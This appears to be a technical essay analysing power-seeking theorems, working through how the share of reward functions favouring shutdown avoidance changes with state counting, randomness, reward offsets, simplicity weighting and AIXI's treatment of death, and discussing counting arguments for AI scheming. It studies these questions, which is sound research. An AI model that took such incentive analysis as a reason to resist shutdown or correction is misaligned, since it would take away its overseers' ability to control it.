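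Randomness weakens the tendency when it takes away the agent's control. If the hub sends the agent to one of the three outcomes at random, staying on is worth only the average of their rewards. With uniform rewards, switching off is then optimal half the time. If the agent's choice takes effect with probability p and chance picks the outcome otherwise, switching off is optimal with probability 1/2 − p/4, or 0.275 at p = 0.9. For one agent, this loss of control can change the optimal choice from staying on to switching off but not the reverse, because an average is never higher than the largest value in it.

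Randomness can reverse which choice is optimal for more of the reward functions in an orbit. Suppose the hub offers two actions. One leads to outcome X with probability 0.7 and to outcome Y with probability 0.3, and the other reverses these probabilities. Take the orbit of reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to all the others. If the 0 falls on the off state, the agent goes on to the hub. If it falls on X or Y, the agent switches off, because a certain 1 is better than a 70% chance of 1. If it falls on the start or the hub, the two choices are equally good in the long run. Switching off is therefore better under two of the reward functions and going on under only one, even though the hub offers two options and shutdown only one.

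Even at odds of 99 to 1, switching off still wins by two votes to one, although the agent now gains only 0.01 per step by choosing it. Under independent uniform rewards, the share in favour of going on barely changes, from 2/3 without randomness to 0.663 at 99 to 1. At 70 to 30, it is 0.567.

*The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* conjectures that environments which "almost" have the right symmetries should also "almost" obey the theorems. The post sketches an argument for the case of independent uniform rewards, where the probability that an action is optimal should vary smoothly with the options available. The calculations here fit that expectation, but they also show that it does not extend to the vote in every orbit, where a tiny disturbance can break many ties in the same direction.

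### Opening a side route

Adding a route between branches can violate the reachability condition in the optimality part of Proposition 6.9. For example, a fork's left entrance leads to one place, A, and its right entrance leads to two, B and C. The agent can stay in any of the three. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

If we add an action that leads from the start directly to C, the agent usually takes it when C is the best place. The agent then goes through the right-hand entrance only if the entrance itself has a higher reward than C. Going right is now optimal with probability 5/12. It is still more likely to be optimal than going left, although the condition no longer holds.

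Adding a second direct route, this one to B, makes going left more likely to be optimal than going right. The probability that going right is optimal falls to 1/6, while the probability for going left stays at 1/3. The agent ends up in B or C just as often as before, but it seldom needs to go right to get there.

Shutdown avoidance is less sensitive to such shortcuts. The shortcuts add no new destinations, and no route to another destination can pass through a terminal off state, so the far-sighted share stays the same.

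### The changes compared

The table starts from the hub with three outcomes and a share of 3/4. Agents are far-sighted except where the change involves the discount rate. "On → off" means the change can turn a choice to stay on into a choice to switch off, but not the reverse.

| Change | Theorem's condition | Share favouring staying on | One optimal agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the states | holds | 3/4 | no change if rewards move with states | definitions |
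| Increase outcomes from 3 to 9 | holds, with more copies | 9/10 | off → on | Turner and Tadepalli prove the share; calculation for the agent |
| Cut outcomes from 3 to 1 | strict form fails | 1/2 | on → off | calculation |
| Expand shutdown to 12 harmless states | now favours shutdown side | 1/5 | on → off | Thorstad applies the theorem; calculation for the share and agent |
| Let the agent move both ways between off and hub | off state no longer terminal | 4/5 for the first move, at much lower stakes | off → on for the first move | Turner and colleagues prove the POWER bound; calculation for the rest |
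| Reduce γ to 0 | strict form fails | 1/2 | either direction | calculation |
| Lengthen the route, with γ fixed below 1 | long-run condition holds | falls towards 1/2 (uniform rewards) | either direction | calculation |
| Make failed moves end in shutdown | fails | 3/4 | no change | calculation |
| Let chance pick the outcome | fails | 1/2 (uniform rewards) | on → off | calculation |
| Add a shortcut to an existing outcome | holds for shutdown, can fail for other choices | 3/4 | no change for shutdown | Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result; calculation for the share |

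## Does the answer depend on what counts as one state?

Every share calculated so far depends on how the modeller divided the environment into states. Suppose the hub is a corridor and its three outcomes are rooms in which a robot can park for good, facing north or south. The off state is a bay where a clamp holds the robot in a single heading. If we list one state per room, the robot has four possible final states, counting the off state, and with independent rewards switching off is optimal for a far-sighted agent with probability 1/4. If we list each combination of room and heading instead, without changing the building or the robot, there are seven final states and the probability falls to 1/7. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the POWER of the corridor also rises, from 3/4 to 6/7.

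If the two headings in each room must share a reward, the probability goes back to 1/4, so the longer list alone doesn't change it. The probability changes because assuming independent rewards means something different on each list. On the short list, the assumption gives the agent preferences between rooms. On the long list, it also makes the agent care about its heading as much as its room, and gives each room two chances to hold the best reward.

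Turner and colleagues call independent uniform rewards the maximum-entropy distribution, which is roughly the one that builds in the fewest assumptions. But applying it to the seven states builds in a definite assumption about the three rooms. The best reward available in a room is then the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3, while the reward for being off averages 1/2.

Splitting states can also raise the probability that switching off is optimal. If the clamp lets the robot choose its heading in the bay too, switching off accounts for two of eight endings, and the probability returns to 1/4. If we split only the off state, into versions that the agent can choose between, the probability rises as it did in Thorstad's Dreamland problem, although in that problem the agent had new places to go. If the robot picks the room but chance decides its heading there, switching off is optimal with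 probability 0.325 under uniform rewards, because each room's value is an average of two draws, which is rarely very high.

How states are counted doesn't change what an individual agent does. A robot that values a room at 3 whichever way it faces, and the off state at 2, stays on whether the room counts as one state or as a separate state for each direction.

Counting orbits still gives a result that depends on how we list the states. With the short list, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem guarantees that at least 3/4 of every orbit favours staying on, and with the long list the guarantee rises to at least 6/7. Keeping the long list and requiring paired states to share a reward doesn't work, because the proof swaps the off state's reward with that of a single ending, such as the first room facing north. The first room facing south keeps its old reward, so the pair no longer matches, and the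 swapped reward function is one we had ruled out. We have to merge the pairs before applying the theorem.

### When are two descriptions the same decision problem?

Computer scientists have standard tests for when states can be treated as one. An *exact bisimulation* sorts the states of an MDP into groups. Two states may share a group only if they have the same reward and if, for every action, they have the same probability of leading into each group. An *MDP homomorphism* maps a larger problem to a smaller one while preserving rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups. It is more flexible because it can also match different actions, so that "left" in one state corresponds to "right" in its mirror image. In either case, an optimal solution to the smaller problem can be translated back into an optimal solution to the original.

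The robot's two headings in a room meet the test's transition condition because both are terminal, so they count as one state if and only if they have the same reward. That criterion is sensible when the reward function is known, but the power-seeking theorems don't specify a particular reward function.

Dropping the reward condition makes the test useless, because all the states of any MDP can then go in one group. Every action leads from that group back to itself with certainty, so all the states pass, and every MDP becomes equivalent to one with a single state. Requiring rewards to match under every possible reward function makes the test too strict. For any two states, some reward function gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so no two states can ever merge.

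A plain renaming pairs the states of two models one to one. It needs no reward function and preserves every count, but it can't merge states. To merge states for a whole class of agents, we need a restricted family of reward functions. We can then treat two states as one if they behave alike and no reward function in the family distinguishes them, so the choice of family determines which states count as one.

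### Does the agent's interface fix the list?

Turner once accepted that the theorems rest on subjective modelling choices, but he argues against that view in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He considers the objection that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost might really be "5 googolplex" different terminal states, in which case most reward functions would favour dying immediately.

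Turner replies that the designers of a trained system decide what it receives as input, such as game screens or camera images, and what its outputs do, such as driving particular motors. If the next input depends only on the present input and the latest action, these input and output encodings and the workings of the task determine the MDP. The claim about the ghost is then a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die.

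This does rule out invented states. If the robot's input is a room number, it has four places to end up, and if the input includes a compass reading, it has seven. An observer can check which input the robot has by inspecting it, without running it.

Adam Shimi, a researcher who commented on the post, replied that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of interface. An encoding of Pac-Man could have just three states, for the start, death by ghost and survival, and surviving would then offer no more options than dying. Shimi thought the theorems still had value. He argued that an agent with such a crude encoding would play badly and that an encoding full of irrelevant detail would be unwieldy, so he expected the reasonable encodings in between to give similar answers.

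Turner agreed that more than one encoding is possible. To predict what an agent will do, he would take the environment, consider the encodings its builders might supply, choose a distribution of reward functions for each encoding, and see what the theory implies. He found it plausible that the encoding would make little practical difference, but he didn't claim that it would.

The robot example shows how much the result of this procedure depends on the choice of reward distribution. Both of the robot's encodings are reasonable, since a compass helps with steering. If an engineer installs one and we again assume independent rewards, the probability that switching off is optimal drops from 1/4 to 1/7. If we instead assume that nobody will reward the robot for its heading, the probability stays at 1/4. The encoding determines which states could receive different rewards, which settles the question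 about googolplex ghosts, but it doesn't determine how rewards are likely to be spread over those states.

Pac-Man has the same problem in a milder form. In *MDPs are not subjective*, the version of the post on Turner's own site, the game-over screen shows the final configuration of the game. Deaths in different corners therefore lead to different states, and an unrestricted count includes agents that care where they die.

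### Attaching rewards to features

In *The Causes of Instrumental Convergence and Power-Seeking*, a sequence of blog posts that supplements his thesis, Turner observes that designers reward features, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, rather than giving each state its own number. Most ways of shuffling such a reward among the states would produce a reward function nobody would specify.

The answer for the robot changes with the choice of feature, even though its seven endings stay the same. In each row below, the off state and each value of the feature get independent rewards.

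| What the reward depends on | Distinct endings besides off | Chance that switching off is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot is on or off | 1 | 1/2 |
| Heading | 2 | 1/3 |
| Room | 3 | 1/4 |
| Room and heading | 6 | 1/7 |

Features can strengthen a guarantee as well as weaken it. In one of Turner's examples, the agent can stay in one of two places on the left or one of three on the right. For raw states, the guarantee covers only half of every orbit, as in the earlier comparison of two states with three. Turner then makes reward depend only on the shape drawn on the floor. The left has a triangle and a blank square, and the right has a circle, a star and a blank square. Swapping the triangle with the circle or the star gives two copies, so the guarantee rises to 2/3.

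He also gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping two states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the robot's case, swapping the off state with one heading in one room doesn't correspond to any swap of rooms, but the counting argument still works when applied directly to the rooms.

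When features are quantities, the argument can fail altogether. Suppose reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two map coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two sides look identical in a diagram of moves. But if both weights are negative, every agent goes left. Exchanging the weights leaves both negative, so the orbit has no right-favouring members to balance the left-favouring ones.

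Turner applies the same reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II, though he didn't train any agents to test it. He considers rewards that put a weight on each resource an agent holds at the end of the game. If at least one weight is positive, he expects training to produce agents that gather that resource and so have reason to survive. If all the weights are negative, he expects agents to get rid of their resources, after which they have no reason to avoid losing. One reader objected that an agent with a huge starting stock might have to build factories to use it up, or cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner accepted that this could happen in other games, but not in StarCraft as it is, where players start with little. Whether an agent that wants fewer resources has reason to seek power therefore depends on the details of the game.

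### Attaching rewards to histories

An agent may care about the whole course of events, not just how they end. Suppose a machine has a screen and makes three moves. The first either switches it off or keeps it on, and the other two are each left or right. While the machine is on, the screen shows the latest move. Once it is off, the screen stays dark whatever moves follow. After the third move, the screen no longer changes.

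If the agent cares only about the final screen, switching off allows one outcome (dark) and staying on allows two (left or right). If it cares about the sequence of screens, switching off still allows one outcome, but staying on allows four: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. If it also cares about its moves, switching off allows four outcomes too, because the four pairs of moves count as different even though the screen stays dark.

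| What the agent's values attach to | Endings after switching off | Endings after staying on | Chance that switching off is optimal | The same with ten later moves instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/1,025 |
| Moves and screens | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These figures assume independent values, but the pattern holds in every orbit. In the first two rows, each ending on the "stay on" side can trade places with the dark ending, which guarantees shares of at least 2/3 and 4/5, respectively, in favour of staying on. In the third row, the two halves of the tree can trade places, so equal numbers of each orbit's members strictly favour each side.

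Turner reaches the same ordering with a larger example. An agent flips one pixel of a 100-by-100 image at each of 50 steps, and it permanently loses control if it flips the first pixel first. Staying in control leaves 10^196 possible sequences of images, while losing it leaves one. He concludes that the tendency to seek power is moderate for rewards on states, extremely strong for values over sequences of observations, and absent for values over sequences of actions and observations. In the last case, he says, optimal behaviour looks like random twitching.

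The answer still depends on what counts as one state if we count preferences instead of utility functions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are consistency conditions on preferences between gambles, and an agent that satisfies them acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Turner shows that shuffling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences shuffles the matching utility function in the same way, so the shares are equal. Learning that an agent has coherent preferences over sequences of screens is therefore some evidence that it will stay on, but it is no evidence either way if the preferences are over moves and screens.

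In the third row of the table, as with the robot's compass, recording the moves splits one dark ending into four. A commenter called ofer used this against Turner in the discussion of *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In any environment where agents tend to avoid shutdown, adding a device that logs every action and affects nothing else makes each sequence of actions lead to its own state. Under independent rewards, every state then has the same POWER. The commenter argued that it makes no sense for such a log to remove the tendency to avoid shutdown.

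Turner replied that adding the log does not remove the tendency if we keep the old reward functions. They all ignore the log, so in the enlarged environment their rewards are no longer independent across states, and they favour what they favoured before. The tendency disappears only if we draw new reward functions that treat every entry in the log as something an agent might care about. Such functions can reward any behaviour. Turner challenged the reader to write a reward over ordinary Pac-Man screens that makes it optimal for a far-sighted player to begin by circling the level anticlockwise. Suitable functions exist but are hard to find. With a log, the reward can simply be 1 if the log begins with those moves and 0 otherwise.

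But ofer argued that security camera footage could serve the same purpose as a log, and that if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the positions of all the atoms in a room may already reveal everything the agent has done there. Turner answered that a destroyed robot no longer influences the footage, while ofer's device keeps recording choices after the robot has been blown up.

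On real machines this difference seems decisive. Suppose the log in the small tree stops when the machine switches off. There is then one ending on the "off" side and four on the other, so the probability that switching off is optimal is 1/5. For an agent that previously cared only about the final screen, recording the moves has strengthened the tendency to stay on, from 2/3 to 4/5. So ofer was right that a finer description gives no safer answer, because adding detail can make the tendency overwhelming or remove it, depending on whether the agent's choices still leave traces after shutdown.

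In a related exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the claim that "most" utility functions lead agents to seek power depends heavily on how one counts. If an agent makes some of its moves at random, any simple utility function will eventually conflict with one of those moves, so the agent can be described as maximising only an enormously complicated one. In the small tree, one could record whatever the machine did, assign that history a utility of 1 and every other history 0, and call its behaviour optimal.

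Turner said that his claim was about reward functions, and he shared Ngo's suspicion that utility functions drawn uniformly over whole histories of the universe might show no tendency to favour power. Reward functions have more structure because rewards usually add up over time and depend on what the agent observes. A method of earning reward that works once therefore tends to work again, and an agent that stays on can keep using it. Turner thought that simple utility functions over histories might mostly favour power too, but restricting the claim to simple functions adds an assumption about which goals are likely.

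Ngo also thought that optimal policies deserved no attention, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that Ngo had been right. Ngo argued too that the goals an agent might learn are very different from reward functions, and Turner accepted that this was important. Turner now thinks the theorems are relevant to an agent's internal utility functions, defined over whatever concepts the agent uses to plan.

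### What a principled division would need

If Turner's later view is correct, the designers' encoding may also list the wrong states. A robot can receive a compass reading but not use it in planning, or work out its heading from shadows without a compass.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* offers one limit on how finely to divide states. A reward function can treat two states differently even though no experiment could tell them apart, so the paper proposes defining states by the observable consequences of the agent's interaction with its environment. That would merge hidden versions of the same ghost. It would presumably also merge all the ways of being off if an agent that is off observes nothing, even if an outsider could distinguish many. But the robot can observe its heading, so the two ways of parking in a room would remain separate, whether or not its reward depends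 on heading.

An agent's behaviour may not show which differences matter to it. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) examines how much information about the world one can extract from an optimal policy for a particular goal, partly in the hope of telling when a system's performance can be trusted. If a robot cares only which room it is in, then parking facing north, parking facing south and alternating between the two are all optimal, so its habits needn't reveal whether it is indifferent to its heading. If someone later put a window in the north wall, we would still have to find out whether facing the window counts as a new outcome for this robot or the same one as before.

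Before counting reward functions, we would need a non-arbitrary way to divide the environment into states. It would have to specify which differences the agent can detect and bring about, which of those matter to its goals, and how both carry over to places it hasn't yet seen. The interface and the transitions mostly determine the first, but they leave the other two open. Specifying those requires already knowing a good deal about what the agent wants, and counting over all reward functions was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

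## Which assumptions about the reward function carry the result?

Counting reward functions doesn't require knowing what an agent wants. Turner and colleagues prove their results on optimal actions for every probability distribution over reward functions, and their results on POWER for every distribution with bounded rewards. The distribution may put all its probability on one reward function, as when we know exactly what an agent will maximise. But the theorem is still about the whole orbit, and we can't tell from it whether that one function is in the majority for which the result holds. To get from "most of the orbit" to "probably", we also need an assumption about how likely the members of the orbit are.

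### From a vote to a probability

In the hub environment with three outcomes, one orbit consists of the six reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. A far-sighted agent goes on if the 1 is on an outcome, switches off if it is on the off state, and is indifferent if it is on the start or the hub. Going on is therefore strictly better under three of the reward functions, and switching off under one. If a designer picks among the six with equal probability, going on is strictly better with probability 1/2 and switching off with probability 1/6. If the designer is ten times as likely to pick the off state as any other, these probabilities become 1/5 and 2/3, even though the orbit and the three-to-one count are unchanged.

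When rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, the extra premise already holds. Permuting the states doesn't change such a distribution, so its orbit has only one member, and the claim about most members of the orbit becomes an ordinary inequality between two probabilities (Lemma B.3). This argument doesn't require independence. For example, if one state chosen uniformly at random gets all the reward, the rewards are strongly dependent, but permuting the states still doesn't change the distribution. Statisticians call distributions with this property *exchangeable*, and assuming exchangeability amounts to assuming that reward functions in the same orbit are equally likely.

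A weaker assumption is enough for some predictions. Turner and Tadepalli's proof matches each reward function that favours switching off with n partners that favour going on. If no such function is more than c times as likely as any of its partners, the odds in favour of going on are at least n to c. With three outcomes behind the hub, going on remains at least as likely as switching off even if designers are three times as likely to choose a shutdown-favouring function as each of its partners. With 99 outcomes, the factor can be 99. So adding outcomes can make the prediction more robust, but only if agents are about as likely to want the new outcomes as the old ones.

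No such bound exists if the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. Switching off is then certain to be optimal. A mixture can also reverse the prediction. Suppose designers produce this shutdown-seeking agent with probability p, and otherwise produce an agent with independent rewards. With k outcomes behind the hub, switching off is more likely than not to be optimal once p exceeds (k − 1)/(2k). This threshold is 1/3 for three outcomes and stays below 1/2 for any k, so if designers succeed half the time, adding outcomes can't restore the original prediction.

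### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad uses a shutdown-seeking agent in the two-room environment to argue that shufflings are "motivationally inert". The agent assigns the states (off, start, L0, L1, L2, R0, R1, R2) the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). Swapping the values of the off state and R2 makes the agent go right, while swapping the off state's value with that of one of the left-hand inner states makes it go left.

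These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For a far-sighted agent, staying on is strictly better in 1,210 of them, switching off is strictly better in 321, and the two tie in 149. The theorem is right about the majority, but Thorstad's agent has one of the 321 arrangements that favour shutdown.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad considers two ways to make the count relevant. First, it might describe how an agent deliberates when it is uncertain about its own rewards. But such an agent maximises expected reward under the probabilities it has. Those probabilities already include its uncertainty, so it has no reason to consider shuffled versions of them. Second, the count might describe how the agent could have turned out if its designers or training environment had been slightly different. Thorstad argues that this reading requires evidence that a slight difference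 could have produced a shuffled reward.

Thorstad's street-crossing case shows why he doubts it. If helping the old lady has a value of 1 and robbing her has a value of −100, one of the two possible arrangements of these values makes crime the better choice. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises this to 18 of 24 arrangements. Each extra crime adds a partner to the count in the bound above, but a very improbable one. He thinks a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could likewise learn reliably that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

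Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this by allowing that members of an orbit may not be equally likely. They write that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions if one has no prior information. But they note that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they need a separate argument for this difficulty. Without one, the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement.

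I think Thorstad is right that the count doesn't supply that argument. But designers with good judgement won't necessarily choose rewards that favour shutdown. A reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else is easy to write down, but hardly anyone would want the resulting agent. Someone building a delivery robot will reward it for delivering parcels, which gives it a reason to stay on at least until it has made the delivery. Thorstad's example works because he assumes the alternatives to shutdown involve grievous harm. If most of the alternatives are harmless jobs, designers who choose well may produce agents that avoid shutdown even more often than the count suggests. Their judgement would make the harmful outcomes less likely without necessarily making shutdown more likely.

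Training, as well as design, can make some goals more likely than others, because training rules out goals that would have produced different behaviour. One can also model uncertainty about desires directly instead of counting goals, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow does by drawing desires at random.

### Counting goals and weighting them by simplicity

A wider dispute about trained AI systems involves the same step from a count to a probability. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The argument, which they take from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that many different goals could motivate a schemer, while good behaviour without scheming requires fairly specific goals, so we should expect training to produce a schemer,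 other things being equal.

Belrose and Pope make a parallel argument about *overfitting*, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most of the others wrong. If training picked among these functions at random, it would nearly always produce a useless network, but trained networks do generalise to new problems. Networks can also represent the bad functions, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that fitted their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

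Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. The crudest division, into the event happening or not happening, gives every event a probability of one half. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

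That estimate relies on further claims about how networks learn. The overfitting example shows only that a large count doesn't establish a high probability, so we can't infer how trained systems will behave directly from the power-seeking theorems. It gives no reason to think the theorems are false, since they are about the count.

A commenter on the post replied that a sensible counting argument never predicted overfitting. The commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a simple rule leaves more of a program free to vary. Suppose programs are 20 binary digits long. A rule that takes up 5 digits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs implement it, while a rule that takes up 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 do. A program picked at random is therefore 1,024 times as likely to implement the simpler rule. Rules that generalise tend to be simpler than rules that overfit,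 so counting programs instead of functions favours generalisation.

Another commenter asked what counting still contributes once simplicity sets the weights. Most lottery tickets lose, but we can infer that ours will probably lose only because every ticket has the same chance. The reply was that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities, and that most goals still differ from human values under every reasonable weighting. Even if that were correct, it wouldn't restore the prediction about the hub, because a goal can differ from human values without giving an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

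Weighting goals by simplicity can entirely cancel the effect of adding outcomes. Suppose each agent wants to end up in exactly one terminal state, specified by a binary code. The first digit indicates whether the agent wants to be off. If it doesn't, four more digits specify which of 16 other outcomes it wants. A goal that takes n digits to describe gets a weight of 1/2^n. Wanting to be off then has a weight of 1/2, and the 16 other outcomes have a weight of 1/32 each, which also adds up to 1/2. If there are 256 other outcomes, specifying one takes eight more digits instead of four, so each has a weight of 1/512 and their combined weight is still 1/2.

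| How we weight the goals | Chance that switching off is optimal, 16 outcomes | Chance with 256 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1/17 | 1/257 |
| By simplicity, with "off or on" as the first digit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two columns describe separate populations of agents, each built for its own environment, so no individual agent changes its behavior between them. But a prediction based on the first row, that larger environments produce more shutdown avoidance, would be wrong about the agents in the second row.

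The result also depends on the code. If the code instead listed the off state with the outcomes and described them all at equal length, the weights would be equal again. Belrose and Pope make a related objection to simplicity arguments for scheming. They argue that a short description makes a hypothesis likely only if the language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, in which case calling a hypothesis simple just means that it is likely.

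A later post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how to choose the chord.

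The orbits avoid part of this difficulty. Once we have a list of states, each orbit of reward functions is finite, and there is only one way to weight its members equally. We still have to choose the list and ask whether the process that produces agents weights the members equally. The post gives an example from biology, which assumes that most of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs. Yet natural selection reliably produces legs. The post's conclusion is more moderate than that of Belrose and Pope. It gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how people actually train systems.

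### Changing the rewards and leaving the environment alone

An engineer can also change an agent's rewards without changing the states or transitions. Adding the same number b to every state's reward doesn't affect the agent's choices. The counts in every visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), so every policy's value rises by b/(1 − γ) and the best policy stays the best. Each state's POWER rises by b, so the differences in POWER between states stay the same.

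The result changes if the engineer adds a constant to the reward only in states where the agent is running. Consider a far-sighted agent that values the off state at 2 and its best outcome while running at 3, so it keeps running. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward lowers these values to 0.5 and 1.5, and the agent still keeps running. Subtracting 1.5 only from the running states lowers the best outcome to 1.5 but leaves the off state at 2, so the agent switches off. A running cost, such as a charge for electricity, could have this effect.

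For a population of far-sighted agents, suppose each terminal state first gets an independent reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. The engineer then subtracts a charge c, between 0 and 1, from every running state. With k outcomes, switching off is optimal with probability

c + (1 − cᵏ⁺¹)/(k + 1)

If the engineer pays a bonus b for running instead, the probability is (1 − b)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1).

| Change to every running state | 3 outcomes | 9 outcomes | 99 outcomes |
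|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.6% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| +0.25 | 7.9% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| none | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| −0.25 | 49.9% | 35% | 26% |
| −0.5 | 73.4% | 60% | 51% |
| −1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding outcomes still makes switching off less common, except in the last row, but it can't bring the share of agents that switch off below c. With very many outcomes, the best of them is worth close to 1 before the charge and close to 1 − c after it, and a fraction c of agents value the off state more than that. With a charge of 0.5, a majority of agents therefore switch off however many outcomes the environment offers.

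This doesn't contradict the theorem. After the penalty, the rewards are no longer exchangeable, because only the off state is exempt. The orbit of the new distribution has six members, one for each state that could be exempt. Going on is more likely to be optimal in the five where a different state is exempt, which is most of the orbit, but the engineer has chosen the one where the off state is exempt.

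### What is death worth to the agent?

In these calculations, shutdown is a state with its own reward. Other models leave death out of the list of states, so the value of death depends on an easily overlooked convention. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward.

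AIXI's model of the world assigns probabilities to what the agent will receive next, and these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities after some action add up to 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of receiving nothing more and never acting again. They prove that the shortfall can also be treated as the chance of entering a permanent death state with a reward of 0, and that for an agent maximising its expected reward, each policy has the same value under either interpretation (Theorem 5). So the agent treats death as worth 0, although its design doesn't specify a value for death.

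An agent that already knows how its environment works avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if all its rewards are zero or positive, provided some action has a value other than zero (Theorem 7). If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 can therefore turn an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks death. The value of death stays at 0 after the subtraction because death is not a state here and has no reward to lower. In the standard set-up, where probabilities add up to 1 and death is an ordinary state, the subtraction would also lower the reward for being dead, and the agent's behaviour would not change.

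This gives an incentive to survive that doesn't come from keeping options open. If the off state in the hub example is worth 0 and all other rewards are positive, the agent stays on even if the hub leads to only one outcome. If the other rewards are negative, it switches off even if the hub leads to a million. The number of outcomes matters again when rewards can have either sign. If each outcome's reward is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, a far-sighted agent switches off only when all k are negative, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. With three outcomes, this is 1/8, compared with 1/4 when the off state's reward is drawn the same way as the others.

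A programmer can introduce the same fixed zero without AIXI's unusual probabilities by ending an agent's run at shutdown and giving no reward afterwards. If a later version treats shutdown as a state and shifts its reward by the same amount as the other states' rewards, an agent that used to seek shutdown may start to avoid it, even though the machine and its surroundings have not changed.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how likely it thinks death is. Martin and colleagues prove that, on the course of action AIXI follows, its estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero, even if the true danger persists (Theorem 11). This happens because AIXI can learn only from risks it survives. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An AIXI with positive rewards would thus keep avoiding the cliff but stop taking precautions against a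 danger it had repeatedly survived.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent designed to seek death would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it was superintelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would still be dangerous, that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge, and that agents people can actually build may behave differently. An engineer who later worked on the system could also undo the device by rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1, a change that would be harmless in an ordinary MDP but here would give the agent a reason to stay alive.

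## Does the tendency persist in agents that are not optimal?

AIXI and the far-sighted agents in the hub example always pick the best available plan, but trained systems make mistakes, settle for results that are good enough, and never discover most of what they could do. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the counting argument still holds for many agents with these flaws. Their proof requires a decision procedure to respond in a certain way when someone rearranges its settings, and they call procedures that do so *retargetable*.

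### What retargetability requires

A decision procedure takes a setting and produces an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The setting might be an agent's utility function or the reward function that a programmer gives to a learning algorithm. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. A setting favours A if it makes the procedure more likely to produce an outcome in A than one in B.

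The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For *n-fold* retargetability, each orbit needs n rearrangements, and they must meet three conditions for every setting in the orbit that favours A:

- Each rearrangement turns the setting into one that favours B.
- Every setting produced in this way is a permitted one.
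- Different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even if they start from different settings that favour A.

Each setting that favours A then has n partners of its own that favour B, so in every orbit at least n settings favour B for each one that favours A. This is the same counting argument as for optimal policies, and it does not require the procedure to be optimal.

The result can weaken if we permit fewer settings. In the earlier Pac-Man example, the ghost, the apple and the cherry have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If the designers always give the apple 0, only two of the six orders are left, and a maximiser dies in one of them. Swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's no longer gives a permitted setting, so the guarantee falls from a two-to-one ratio in favour of survival to a tie.

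### Six orders and six procedures

The table gives the chance that Pac-Man ends up with the ghost under each ordering of the utilities. The satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 3. The Boltzmann chooser picks each ending with probability proportional to e raised to that ending's utility, so it usually takes the best ending but sometimes takes a worse one. The stubborn procedure always picks the ghost.

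| Ghost, apple, cherry | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer | Random | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
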